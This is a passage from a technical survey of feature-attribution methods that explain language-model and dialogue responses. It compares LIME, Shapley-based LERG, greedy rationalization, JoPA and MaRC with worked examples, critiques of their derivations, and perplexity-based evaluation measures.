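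Ribeiro and colleagues used this method on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. In one post, the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" received high scores. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned from the format of the posts. However, a linear model scores each word separately, so it can't correctly describe the effect of two words that matter only in combination. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist.

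### Averaging over subsets with the Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are the *M* input words, and *v*(*S*) is the probability of the response when the model receives only the words in *S*. The score of word *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq x \setminus \{x_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{x_i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

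The bracket is the gain from adding word *i* to the words in *S*. The words can be added to an empty message one at a time in any order, and the fraction in front of the bracket weights the gain by the share of these orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average gain from adding the word, over all orders. The order only determines which subsets the model receives, and the words keep their original positions in the message.

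In any single order, the gains add up to the difference between the full message and the empty one, because each step starts where the previous one ended. The averages therefore add up to the same difference, as *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) proves. Exact calculation uses every subset of the words, and the number of subsets grows from 128 for a seven-word message to more than a million for a 20-word one, so in practice researchers average over a random sample.

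Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions on linear explanations:

- The scores, plus a constant for the empty input, add up to the model's output.
- A missing word scores zero.
- If a model changes so that a word's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other words are, its score doesn't fall.

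LIME generally breaks the first or third condition because Ribeiro and colleagues chose its weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that their proof leaves the choice of the function *v* open. For a response of several words, it matters a great deal whether *v* is a probability or the logarithm of a probability.

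### Probabilities or logarithms

Suppose a message has two words, A and B, and the response also has two words. The table gives invented probabilities for each response word. The second response word is less common, and each of its probabilities is a tenth of the first word's.

| Input words the model receives | First response word | Second response word |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| A | 0.20 | 0.020 |
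| B | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.040 |

Let *v* be the probability of the first response word. Adding input word A first raises *v* from 0.01 to 0.20, a gain of 0.19. Adding A after B raises *v* from 0.02 to 0.40, a gain of 0.38. A's Shapley score is the average of these gains, 0.285. Adding B raises *v* by 0.01 if B comes first and by 0.20 if it comes after A, so B's score is 0.105. The two scores add up to 0.39, the full rise from 0.01 to 0.40.

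If *v* is the natural logarithm of the probability, A adds ln 20 ≈ 3.00 in both orders, because it makes the response word 20 times as likely whether or not B is present. B doubles the probability in both orders, so it adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69. These scores sum to ln 40 ≈ 3.69, which matches the fortyfold rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.40.

The ratios are the same for the second response word, so its log scores are still 3.00 and 0.69, but its probability scores shrink to 0.0285 and 0.0105. By the probability scores, A mattered ten times as much to the first response word as to the second, although it made each of them 20 times as likely. Tuan and colleagues compare relative changes to avoid this distortion.

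Log scores can exaggerate an input word's effect on unlikely tokens. An input word that raises a response token's probability from 0.000001 to 0.0001 scores 4.6, although the token remains extremely unlikely, while a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 scores only 1.4. A few unlikely tokens can therefore outweigh all the others in a response's total score.

### How LERG computes its scores

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already linked input words to response words. A second neural network produced their altered inputs, and it tended to replace words instead of deleting them. One rewrite of "Students said they looked forward to his class" was "Students know they looked forward to his meal". For each word *y*ⱼ of the original response, they then estimated the probability that it would appear in the new response *ỹ* to a rewritten input *x̃*:

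$$P(y_j \in \tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_i \theta_{ij}\, m_i\Bigr)$$

Here *m*ᵢ is 1 if the original word *i* remains after the rewriting, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and θᵢⱼ is the strength of the link.

LERG also produces a matrix of scores, Φ, with a row for each input token and a column for each response token. The seven words of "What do you mean it doesn't matter" and a three-token response give 21 scores. Unlike Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, Tuan and colleagues keep the response fixed, always using the human reply from the dataset.

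The first version, LERG_L, adapts LIME. It divides each response token's probability by its probability given the full message, then fits a linear model to these ratios:

$$\Phi_j = \arg\min_{\Phi_j}\; \mathbb{E}_m \left( \frac{P(y_j \mid m \circ x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})}{P(y_j \mid x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})} - \sum_i \Phi_{ij}\, m_i \right)^2$$

The second version, LERG_S, adapts the Shapley value and uses differences of logarithms:

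$$\Phi_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{S \subseteq x \setminus \{x_i\}} \bigl[ \log P(y_j \mid S \cup \{x_i\},\, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}) - \log P(y_j \mid S,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}) \bigr]$$

To score *What* with LERG_S, the program draws a random set of the other words, such as *you mean matter*. It runs the model on *you mean matter* and on *What you mean matter*, and records the log-probability of each token in the fixed response each time. The difference for each token is one estimate of that token's score in the *What* row. The program repeats this for many random sets, averages the differences, and moves on to the next word. Tuan and colleagues used 1,000 altered versions of each input.

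The methods give these scores for the invented example. The LIME and LERG_L rows use assumed regression weights of 4 for the full message, 2 for each one-word message, and 1 for the empty message.

| Method | A, first response word | B, first response word | A, second response word | B, second response word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.272 | 0.092 | 0.0272 | 0.0092 |
| Shapley value of the probability | 0.285 | 0.105 | 0.0285 | 0.0105 |
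| LERG_L | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| LERG_S | 3.00 | 0.69 | 3.00 | 0.69 |

Both versions of LERG treat the two response words alike. LERG_L does so by dividing the LIME scores by 0.40 for the first response word and by 0.040 for the second. With the same samples and an exact fit, the ratio only rescales the LIME scores for each response token, so LERG_L can change how much each token counts in a total, but it ranks the input words for any single response token in the same order as LIME.

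Both versions remove input words but keep the earlier tokens of the response. After "I don't", a model may predict *know* almost regardless of the message, so the whole *know* column can be close to zero. The message may still have led to *know* by making "I don't" likely, but that influence appears only in the columns for *I* and *don't*.

### From the matrix to a rationale

A rationale for the whole response needs one score per input word, and the natural way to get it is to add up each row. In LERG_S, this total is the word's score for the whole response, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In the example, A totals about 6.0 and B about 1.4. Totals of probability scores can't be interpreted this way.

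Tuan and colleagues then kept the highest-scoring *k* per cent of the input tokens and joined them in their original order. With *k* = 20, a ten-word message gives a two-word rationale. A word that makes the response less likely has a negative score and is among the first to be removed. They also scored whole phrases, both directly and by averaging their tokens' scores, and got similar results. They chose tokens because the basic unit of a dialogue is hard to define.

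Choosing *k* in advance fixes the length of the rationale, whether one word has all the influence or the influence is spread evenly. The highest-scoring words also don't necessarily make the best set. Suppose *What* and the question mark can each raise the log-probability of a response by 4, with no further gain from having both, and *you* adds 1.5 in any combination. The Shapley value splits the 4 between *What* and the question mark, so they score 2 each and *you* scores 1.5. The two highest-scoring items, *What* and the question mark, together raise the log-probability by 4, while *What* and *you* would raise it by 5.5.

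### The three properties

Tuan and colleagues set out three properties that an explanation of a response should have.

- **Unbiased approximation:** all the scores in the matrix should add up to roughly log *P*(*y* | *x*) − log *P*(*y*), the difference the message makes to the log-probability of the response.
- **Consistency:** if adding an input word always changes the probability of one response token by more than it changes another's, the word should have a higher score for the first token.
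- **Cause identification:** if adding one input word always makes a response token more likely than adding another word does, the first word should have a higher score for that token.

By their account, LERG has all three properties, the Shapley value of the probability has consistency and cause identification, and LIME has only cause identification, provided the regression reaches its best solution.

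The proof of unbiased approximation uses the LERG_S formula, and LERG_L doesn't have this property. In the example, the whole response has probability 0.40 × 0.040 = 0.016 with the full message and 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 without it. The ratio is 1,600, and its logarithm is 7.38. The four LERG_S scores add up to 7.38, but the LERG_L scores add up to 1.82.

Consistency depends on how one measures change. The proof for LERG_S uses differences in log-probability, but the plain Shapley value is also consistent if one uses differences in probability. Consistency is therefore a reason to prefer logarithms only if one has already decided that ratios are the right comparison. The difference must also keep its sign, because a word that cuts a response token's probability to a tenth changes it a lot but should get a low score for that token.

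Even for LERG_S, the sum in the first property is exact only if the random sets follow the Shapley weights. If every set is equally likely, the average is a Banzhaf value, which *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) places in the same family of scores. Suppose a message has three words, and any one of them is enough to raise the log-probability by 4. The word scores then add up to 4 with Shapley values (1.33 per word) but only 3 with Banzhaf values (1 per word).

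Tuan and colleagues also changed at most half of the input at a time, because messages with most of their words missing look unlike ordinary language. This is reasonable, since the model's output for such fragments may be poor evidence of how it treats real messages. But the limit prevents the method from detecting some influence. In the three-word example, at least two words would always remain, so no single word would ever make a difference and all three would score zero. The problem is milder in longer messages, where interchangeable words are unlikely to make up more than half of the text.

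### Problems in the derivation

Tuan and colleagues derive both versions of LERG from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for an altered message *x̃* and for the original message *x*. This divergence is an average of log ratios, weighted by the model's own probabilities. They replace those weights with the probability of drawing *x̃*, on the assumption that *P*(*y* | *x*) = 1, and get

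$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}} \log \frac{P(\tilde{x},\, y_1, \ldots, y_j)}{P(x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_j)}$$

They justify the assumption by noting that the dataset contains only one response per message. This reflects how people collected the data, and the two models in the study typically gave each token of the human reply a probability of only about one twelfth.

The assumption also changes what the formula measures. A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, but the average log ratio is negative whenever the alterations make the response less likely. Removing both words in the example gives ln(0.01/0.40) = −3.69 for the first response word. The formula also contains the joint probability of the message and the response, while the algorithm uses only the probability of the next response token given the message. The published derivation leaves out the remaining factors without explanation.

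Tuan and colleagues derive LERG_L from this formula by dropping the logarithm, arguing that this preserves the order of the scores because the logarithm always increases with its argument. That is true for single ratios, but averaging can change the order. Suppose there are two equally likely tests. Removing word C leaves the response's probability unchanged in one test and cuts it to 1% of its original value in the other, while removing word D cuts it to 30% in both. The average ratio is 0.505 for C and 0.30 for D, so D seems more important because its removal leaves less of the probability, but the average logarithm is −2.30 for C and −1.20 for D, which makes C seem more important.

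They also make a small mistake with the Shapley value, multiplying it by *M*/(*M* − 1) so that the subset weights form a probability distribution, when the weights already add up to 1. *S* can contain from 0 to *M* − 1 words, so it has *M* possible sizes, and the subsets of each size have a combined weight of 1/*M*. The extra factor is the same for every word in a message, so it doesn't affect how the words rank. In the two-word example, it would double the scores, and they would no longer add up to ln 40.

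LERG_S can be defined without the derivation, as the Shapley value of the log-probability of each response token. Its justification is then the argument for comparing ratios. LERG_L is harder to defend in this way because its scores don't add up to any natural quantity. It is best understood as LIME with the response tokens put on a common scale.

### Human replies and the model's own responses

The choice to explain human replies matters more than any of these details. Training a dialogue model usually means reducing its loss, the negative log-probability of the human reply. LERG_S divides the log-probability of that reply among the input words. This is the loss with its sign reversed, so the scores show which words helped the model predict what a person wrote. *Explaining by Removing* treats what to measure as a separate choice, and its survey includes both LossSHAP, which divides a prediction's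 loss among the inputs, and methods that divide the prediction itself.

The human reply is a sensible target for a developer who wants to know which parts of a message the model can use. It is the same for every model, so two models are easy to compare. It is much less useful for finding out why a system gave a bad answer, because the human reply doesn't contain the mistake.

The translation fault that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola planted shows the difference. Their method explained the system's own output and linked "However" to the informal *tu*. If LERG had instead scored a human translation with the formal *vous*, "However" would probably have made *vous* less likely and received a negative score. A developer who examined the whole matrix might have noticed this, but a rationale made of the highest-scoring words would have left "However" out.

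The algorithm can explain a response generated by the model as well as one written by a human. The explainer in the published code, *LERG*, takes the message and the response as separate texts, so a user can supply the model's output as the response. The formulas stay the same, but the earlier response tokens are now the model's own, and the scores explain a response that the model gave. The assumption of one response per message no longer holds, because the model could have produced many others. This matters little for LERG_S, which doesn't depend on that assumption.

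The scores may also become smaller. Suppose "I don't know" has probability 0.125 given the opening message and 0.05 given an empty one. The scores of all seven words then add up to only ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92. This low total would be accurate, because the model gives this response easily whatever the message. But selecting the top 20% of words would still produce a rationale, and small differences between scores, partly due to sampling, would determine which words it contained. A user would need the total score as well as the selected words to see how little the message contributed.

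Tuan and colleagues' concern that a generated response is only one sample from the model's distribution still applies. One way to address it is to score several responses separately. In the honeymoon conversation, *honeymoon* might make both *Bali* and *Fiji* 50 times as likely, giving it a log score of 3.9 for each. Subtracting one score from the other would leave zero, confirming that the word did not affect the choice between them.

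## Searching for the smallest set of words that yields the response

Importance scores rate words one at a time, and the words with the highest scores don't always make the best set. Some methods therefore search for the set directly. Vafa and colleagues look for the smallest set of words from which a language model still makes the same prediction. In one of their examples, GPT-2 predicts *constitutionality* after "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the". The words *Supreme*, *Court*, *challenge* and *the* are enough to produce that prediction.

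### The smallest sufficient subset

Let *c* be the context, meaning all the tokens before the one to explain, and let *c*_S be the tokens of the context that belong to a subset *S*. If *y* is the token the model produced, the problem is

$$\min_{S} |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{w} P(w \mid c_S) = y$$

Here |*S*| is the number of tokens in the subset, and *w* ranges over the vocabulary. A subset qualifies if *y* is still the most likely next token, even if the probability of *y* falls, for example, from 0.9 to 0.2. If several subsets tie for the smallest, Vafa and colleagues accept any one of them.

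Searching for the smallest sufficient subset sets the length of the rationale automatically. If a dialogue model would begin its response with "I" whatever message it received, the smallest sufficient subset for that word correctly contains no message words.

The condition assumes that *y* is the most likely token given the full context, which is true if the model always picks the most likely token. But dialogue models often sample at random, and human replies contain many tokens that the model would not rank first. For such tokens, even the whole message may fail the condition. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by explaining only words that GPT-2 predicted correctly. For dialogue, one could instead require the subset to preserve a fixed share of the token's original probability, such as 80%.

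Finding the smallest subset exactly is impractical. The obvious method is to try all single tokens, then all pairs, and so on until a subset qualifies. If the smallest qualifying subset has six tokens and the context has 100, this can take about 1.3 billion tests, each requiring a run of the model. The problem is also NP-hard, so a method that is fast on every input probably doesn't exist.

### Greedy rationalization

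Vafa and colleagues approximate the solution with greedy rationalization, which works as follows:

1. Start with an empty rationale.
2. If the original token is the model's most likely prediction from the current rationale, stop.
3. Otherwise, try adding each remaining token of the context and record the probability that the model gives to the original token.
4. Keep the addition that gives the highest probability, and return to step 2.

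The search always ends if the full context yields the original token, because in the worst case it adds the whole context. It needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients or attention weights. For the six-token rationale above, it takes at most 585 tests.

In practice, the search starts with the token just before the one being explained, because a transformer computes its next prediction from that token's internal representation. The rationale therefore always includes this token, whether or not it matters. For the first token of a response, the preceding token could be the question mark that ends the message.

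The method extends to models that convert one text into another, such as translation systems. The context then consists of the source text *x* and the tokens already written, and the search may add a token from either:

$$\min_{S_x,\, S_y} |S_x| + |S_y| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{w} P(w \mid x_{S_x},\, y_{S_y}) = y_j$$

*S*ₓ contains the kept source tokens, and *S*_y contains the kept tokens from the output before *y*ⱼ. In dialogue, the source is the message and the output is the response. Greedy rationalization can drop tokens from both, whereas LERG always keeps the earlier response tokens. To explain *know* in "I don't know", greedy rationalization starts with *don't*. If *know* is the most likely next token given that word alone, the rationale is complete and contains no word from the message. Vafa and colleagues tested this two-set version only on German–English translation.

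The search takes little compute when rationales are short. Testing a set of *n* tokens takes about *n*² attention comparisons, and each step tests up to *t* candidates from a context of *t* tokens. Finding a rationale of *m* tokens therefore takes about (1² + 2² + … + *m*²)*t* comparisons, which is on the order of *m*³*t*. For a ten-token rationale and a 1,000-token context, this is about 385,000 comparisons, fewer than the million needed for one pass over the full context.

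That count understates the computation the method needs, because a transformer also does a fixed amount of work for every token it processes. The same search processes about 55,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 for the single pass. On GPT-2 Large, Vafa and colleagues measured an average of 0.30 seconds per rationale. Exhaustive search took more than 60 seconds, even though they ran it only on examples whose smallest rationale had six tokens or fewer. Each response token needs its own search, so at 0.30 seconds per search, a 30-token response would take about nine seconds.

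### When greedy search misses the minimum

A greedy search can go wrong when two words are informative only together. The table gives invented probabilities for a response token under every combination of three message words. In this example, another token is more likely whenever the response token's probability is below 0.5.

| Words kept | Probability of the original token |
|---|---|
| A | 0.10 |
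| B | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 |
| A and B | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.30 |
| B and C | 0.25 |
| A, B and C | 0.65 |

The search first adds C, the single word that gives the response token the highest probability. It then adds A, because A and C together give 0.30, while B and C give 0.25. The rival token is still more probable, so the search adds B and stops with all three words at 0.65. A and B alone would have been enough, at 0.60, but the search never tested that pair because it never removes a word it has added.

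The greedy approach comes from the set cover problem, where the goal is to cover a collection of items with as few sets as possible. Mathematicians have proved a limit on how much worse the greedy solution to that problem can be than the best one. The proof relies on each set covering the same items whatever other sets are chosen, but a word's effect on the response can depend on which other words are present. In the table, A adds 0.50 to the probability when B is present but only 0.10 when C is. The guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to language models, although the greedy method may still work well in practice.

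A second pass that checks whether each word can be removed from the final rationale would fix this mistake, since dropping C leaves 0.60, which is still enough. This takes only a few more tests, but it can't recover a smaller subset made of words that the search never added.

Vafa and colleagues compared the length of greedy rationales with that of the shortest possible ones. They used prompts in which GPT-2 had to complete a word pair, for example by naming the capital after a sentence about landing in Japan. Greedy rationales averaged 1.2 times the minimum length, while rationales built by adding tokens in order of average attention weight averaged 2.6 times. The result is encouraging, but it covers only the 40 prompts whose minimal rationales were short enough for exhaustive search to find. Greedy search may do worse where many words have to act together.

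### Predictions from incomplete messages

The search depends on the model making sensible predictions from fragments, which its training doesn't ensure. Suppose a message has two words and the model receives only the first, *Good*. The missing word is *morning* with probability 0.6 or *night* with probability 0.4. Given the full message, the model responds "Hello" with probability 0.8 to "Good morning" and 0.1 to "Good night". Its prediction from *Good* alone should then be the average over the possible missing words:

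$$P(\text{Hello} \mid \text{Good}) = 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.52$$

A model is compatible if its prediction from an incomplete input matches the average of its predictions over the possible ways to fill in the missing words. Computing that average directly is infeasible for longer gaps, because even two missing words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can be filled in 2.5 billion ways. Vafa and colleagues therefore give the incomplete input directly to the model and treat its output as an estimate of the average.

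This estimate can be very poor for an ordinary model such as GPT-2, which was not trained on texts with gaps. When GPT-2 received only the token *the*, in any position but the first, its most likely next word was another *the*. A greedy search on such a model may add words just to suppress this repetition, and the rationale would then reflect how the model handles gaps.

Vafa and colleagues also showed the problem in an artificial language, where the right answer is known. Each text consisted of 17 random zeros and ones, an equals sign, and a final digit that matched whichever digit was more common. A model given only one of the 17 digits, a 1, should assign a probability of only about 0.6 to a final 1. The probabilities from models with ordinary training did not reflect this uncertainty, although these models predicted the final digit just as well from complete texts.

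The remedy is word dropout, which removes random tokens during training so that the model learns to predict from what is left. Dropping each token with probability one half doesn't work well for long texts. With GPT-2's maximum of 1,024 tokens, 99% of the fragments would contain between 464 and 560 tokens, and fragments of fewer than ten would practically never occur. But a search for small rationales requires the model to predict from short fragments. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the model the full context half the time. The other half of the time, they picked a fragment length uniformly at random and then chose that many tokens at random.

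Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, took 15 hours on one graphics processor. It largely removed the repetition of *the*, and greedy rationales on the word-pair prompts shrank from an average of 13.1 tokens to 7.1. The model's perplexity on complete texts fell from 18.3 to 17.1. Vafa and colleagues think perplexity improved because the test texts resembled the fine-tuning texts more than the original training data, not because of word dropout.

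One objection to the shorter rationales is that, like those of UNIREX, they explain an altered model. The fine-tuned GPT-2 has similar perplexity, so it predicts complete texts about as well as before, but two equally accurate models can rely on different words. Fine-tuning on fragments could well teach a model to rely on fewer words, or to spread its reliance so that losing any one word matters less.

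Searching without fine-tuning also has a drawback, because a 13-token rationale from the original GPT-2 may include words that only compensate for the gaps. A reasonable compromise is to search with the fine-tuned copy and then test the rationale on the original model. If the original also produces the response from those words, they are sufficient for it too. If it doesn't, it may rely on other words or handle the gaps badly, and the test can't distinguish between the two. Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's parameters, which users of commercial assistants usually don't have.

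A compatible model also treats a removed word as unknown. If *not* is removed from "The film was not good", the model's prediction averages over *not*, *very*, *quite* and everything else that fits, whereas deleting *not* and closing the gap would produce the opposite claim. Treating the word as unknown is usually better for an explanation, because the aim is to measure how much knowing the word helped the model.

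### From one token to a whole response

Greedy rationalization produces one rationale per token, but a person who asks why an assistant gave a response usually wants a single explanation. The simplest way to combine the rationales is to take their union. Vafa and colleagues did this on a small scale in their translation tests, combining the rationales for the pieces of a word when the model had split it.

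For a whole response, the union of the word rationales can grow large. Suppose a person asks "Can you recommend a cheap place for dinner near the station tonight?" and the model responds "Try the noodle bar by the platforms". The rationale for *Try* might contain *recommend*, the one for *noodle* might contain *cheap* and *dinner*, and the one for *bar* might contain *place* and *tonight*. The rationales for *by* and *platforms* might contain *near* and *station*, respectively. Each of these rationales has at most two message words, but their union has seven of the message's twelve, including every content word. A user could have guessed that selection without a search.

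The union of the rationales isn't necessarily sufficient either. *Place* and *tonight* may be enough for *bar*, but adding *dinner* could make *restaurant* more likely than *bar*. The combined set therefore needs its own test, even though each rationale passed separately.

One alternative is to count how many response tokens have each message word in their rationale and keep the words with the highest counts. This gives a shorter list, but it would probably leave out a word that determined only one crucial token, such as the name of a drug in a medical answer. Another alternative is to explain only the tokens the user asks about, which works well for a question like "Why noodles?" but not for one about the tone of the whole response.

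A more principled rule applies the original condition to all the response tokens at once:

$$\min_{S} |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{w} P(w \mid x_S,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}) = y_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

Here *S* contains only message words, and the earlier response tokens stay in place. If a subset meets this condition, a model that always picks the most likely token will reproduce the response exactly from those words. The condition is demanding because a single unusual token can force several extra words into the rationale, even if every other token would still be the most likely without them. For most purposes, it is probably enough to keep the probability of the whole response high, even if some tokens become less likely.

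### JoPA: a joint search over the prompt

JoPA (joint prompt attribution) avoids the aggregation problem by using the probability of the whole response. Chang, Cao and colleagues introduced the method as *XPROMPT* (2024), and *JoPA* (2025) is the conference version. The motivating example is the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". The model can infer *doctor* from *patient* and vice versa, so leave-one-out scores rate both words too low and may rank *his* highest.

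JoPA removes *k* tokens together and looks for the set whose removal reduces the probability of the response most. If *m* is a mask over the prompt *x*, the problem is

$$\max_{m} \; P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid m \circ x) \quad \text{such that exactly } k \text{ entries of } m \text{ are } 0$$

The mask drops the rationale and keeps the rest of the prompt, so JoPA searches for necessary words, while greedy rationalization searches for sufficient ones. In the doctor example, the smallest sufficient subset would probably contain only one of *doctor* and *patient*, because the other adds little. With *k* = 2, JoPA should choose both. The user fixes *k* in advance, so JoPA doesn't look for the smallest set. Using probabilities or logarithms matters a lot for importance scores, but it doesn't change the best mask here. *P*(*y* | *x*) is the same for every mask, so either way the best mask is the one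 that makes the response least likely.

JoPA starts with one gradient calculation and masks the *k* tokens with the largest gradients. It then tries to improve the selection by swaps. At each step it draws one masked token to restore and one unmasked token to mask. It keeps the swap if the response becomes less likely, and otherwise returns to the previous mask. Tokens with larger gradients are more likely to be drawn for masking. According to the published algorithm, they are also more likely to be drawn for restoring, which seems backwards and probably wastes some steps, although JoPA still rejects bad swaps.

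The gradient helps mainly at the start. Chang and colleagues tracked the average log-probability of the response, which the search tries to minimize. After one step it was −42.4, compared with −33.9 when the search started without gradients. After 50 steps the two values were −69.4 and −66.4. The full version still improved by about two points between steps 40 and 50, so it had not yet found the best masks.

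Because JoPA accepts only improvements, it can miss the kind of word pair it was designed to find. Suppose a response has probability 0.50 given the full prompt and 0.30 when JoPA masks *his* and *story*. Masking *doctor* and *patient* would reduce it to 0.05, but masking only one of them together with *his* or *story* leaves 0.40. JoPA therefore rejects every single swap towards the better pair, because each would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.40. A good starting selection avoids this problem, but *doctor* and *patient* may well have small gradients for the same reason they have small leave-one-out scores.

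Chang and colleagues tested JoPA on two chat models with seven billion parameters each, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. They used it to explain the models' responses to about 110 prompts from each of three datasets. The first dataset contained instructions, the second contained news items that needed a headline, and the third contained questions from online counselling platforms, such as how to stop thinking about smoking. The counselling questions are the closest to dialogue, though each is a single message with no earlier turns.

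The table gives the probability of the original response after masking three tokens, divided by its probability with the full prompt. The ratio is averaged per response token to adjust for length, and lower values mean the masked tokens mattered more. Chang and colleagues used Captum, a software library, for leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients are averages of gradients at several points between a neutral input and the real one.

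| Method | LLaMA-2, instructions | LLaMA-2, news | LLaMA-2, counselling | Vicuna, instructions | Vicuna, news | Vicuna, counselling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.842 | 0.944 | 0.958 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.972 |
| Attention | 0.791 | 0.899 | 0.916 | 0.831 | 0.714 | 0.950 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.726 | 0.817 | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.821 | 0.941 |
| Captum | 0.602 | 0.910 | 0.760 | 0.654 | 0.376 | 0.811 |
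| JoPA | 0.549 | 0.604 | 0.701 | 0.589 | 0.317 | 0.783 |

This ratio is the inverse of Tuan and colleagues' measure of necessity, so 0.701 means that masking the tokens multiplied the perplexity by about 1.4. A factor of 0.7 per token makes a 100-token response about 10^15 times less likely.

JoPA has the lowest ratio in every column, partly because it is the only method that searches for the mask that minimises the response's probability. A more independent test is to let the model respond to the masked prompt and compare the new response with the original. On the counselling questions, Chang and colleagues measured the overlap in wording with ROUGE-L, which is 1 for identical texts. For LLaMA-2, the overlap was clearly lower with JoPA (0.403) than with Captum (0.494). For Vicuna, it was 0.427 with JoPA and 0.433 with Captum, so searching for joint effects gained almost nothing. Even masking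 three random tokens reduced the overlap to about 0.62 for both models, which suggests that the wording of a response changes easily.

The main comparison also leaves out LERG and other Shapley methods. This is a serious omission because those methods can detect words that substitute for each other, such as *doctor* and *patient*. The results show that a joint search usually beats leave-one-out scores, but not that it beats averaging over subsets, as Shapley methods do.

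JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt on LLaMA-2, while Captum took about 20 to 30 minutes. Chang and colleagues attribute Captum's time to generating the output again token by token. The gap is probably due more to this implementation than to leave-one-out scoring itself, because a transformer can compute the probability of a fixed response in a single pass. Scoring a 100-token prompt would then take about 100 passes, comparable to a JoPA search of 50 or 100 steps.

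### Optimising a continuous mask

JoPA switches tokens on and off, whereas *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* lets each word be partly present. Its method, MaRC, gives word *i* a mask value λᵢ between 0 and 1 and mixes the word's numerical representation *x*ᵢ with that of an uninformative padding token *b*:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \lambda_i x_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\, b$$

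The mask values can now change in small steps, so an ordinary gradient method can improve all of them at once. The objective rewards a high probability of the label given the selected words and a low probability given the remaining ones. This combines the sufficiency that greedy rationalization requires with the necessity that JoPA maximises. A further penalty keeps the selection small.

MaRC also favours continuous passages. Each word has a weight *w*ᵢ and a width σᵢ, and adds *w*ᵢ exp(−*d*²/σᵢ) to the total of a word *d* places away. For example, a word with weight 3 and width 4 adds 3 to its own total, about 2.3 to each neighbour's and about 1.1 to those two places away. An S-shaped function then turns each total into a mask value. The objective rewards large widths, so neighbouring words tend to enter or leave the rationale together, but the mask can still change sharply where that improves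 the predictions.

The experiments covered only classifiers. With a BERT model classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, MaRC agreed best with the passages that people had marked. Its F1 score for individual words was 0.473, compared with 0.425 to 0.436 for the other methods. It did less well on faithfulness, where removing its highest-ranked words reduced the label's probability by an average of 0.518, compared with 0.728 for words ranked by Shapley values. Shapley values also did better on sufficiency. MaRC's search for smooth passages probably explains both its closer agreement with people and its lower faithfulness, because people mark phrases, while a classifier may depend on scattered words.

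In principle, the same procedure could explain a dialogue response by using the response's log-probability in place of the label's. But MaRC needs hundreds of passes and gradient calculations, which take two to three minutes per text even with a model as small as BERT. Chang and colleagues rejected continuous masks because they take this much computation and because rounding the values to 0 or 1 can undo part of the optimisation. A mask value of 0.5 also produces an input that corresponds to no actual word, so the model's response to it may be as unreliable as GPT-2's response to a lone *the*.

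## Testing whether the selected words explain the response

Every extractor returns some words, even for a response that the message barely influenced, so a selection needs testing before anyone relies on it. For most dialogue responses, nobody knows which words the model used, so there is no correct selection to compare with. Researchers instead usually change the message and measure how the probability of the response changes. The changed messages are often not normal sentences, a weakness that affects nearly every result in this section.

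### The two perplexity measures

Tuan and colleagues rank the words of a message by importance score and take the top *k* per cent as the rationale. Let *x*_A be the rationale, *x*_R the rest of the message, and *y* a response of *N* tokens. They measure necessity by the perplexity change of removal:

$$\text{PPLC}_R = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\left[-\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(y_j \mid x_R,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}) + \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(y_j \mid x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})\right]\right)$$

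Subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing, so this is the perplexity of the response without the rationale, divided by its perplexity with the full message. A higher value is better for the extractor. The measure of sufficiency is the perplexity given only the rationale, where a lower value is better:

$$\text{PPL}_A = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(y_j \mid x_A,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})\right)$$

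Suppose the message is "Would you like some coffee before the meeting starts today?" and the response is "Yes please". With *k* = 20, the rationale contains two of the ten words. The table gives invented probabilities for two possible rationales.

| Words the model receives | "Yes" | "please" after "Yes" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole message | 0.50 | 0.32 | 2.5 |
| the message without *like*, *coffee* | 0.20 | 0.05 | 10 |
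| only *like*, *coffee* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 5 |
| the message without *before*, *today* | 0.45 | 0.20 | 3.3 |
| only *before*, *today* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 |

For a two-token response, the perplexity is 1 divided by the square root of the product of the two probabilities. With the whole message, this is 1/√0.16 = 2.5, and without *like* and *coffee* it is 1/√0.01 = 10. The necessity of *like* and *coffee* is therefore 10/2.5 = 4, and their sufficiency is 5. *Before* and *today* do worse on both measures, with a necessity of 1.3 and a sufficiency of 10.

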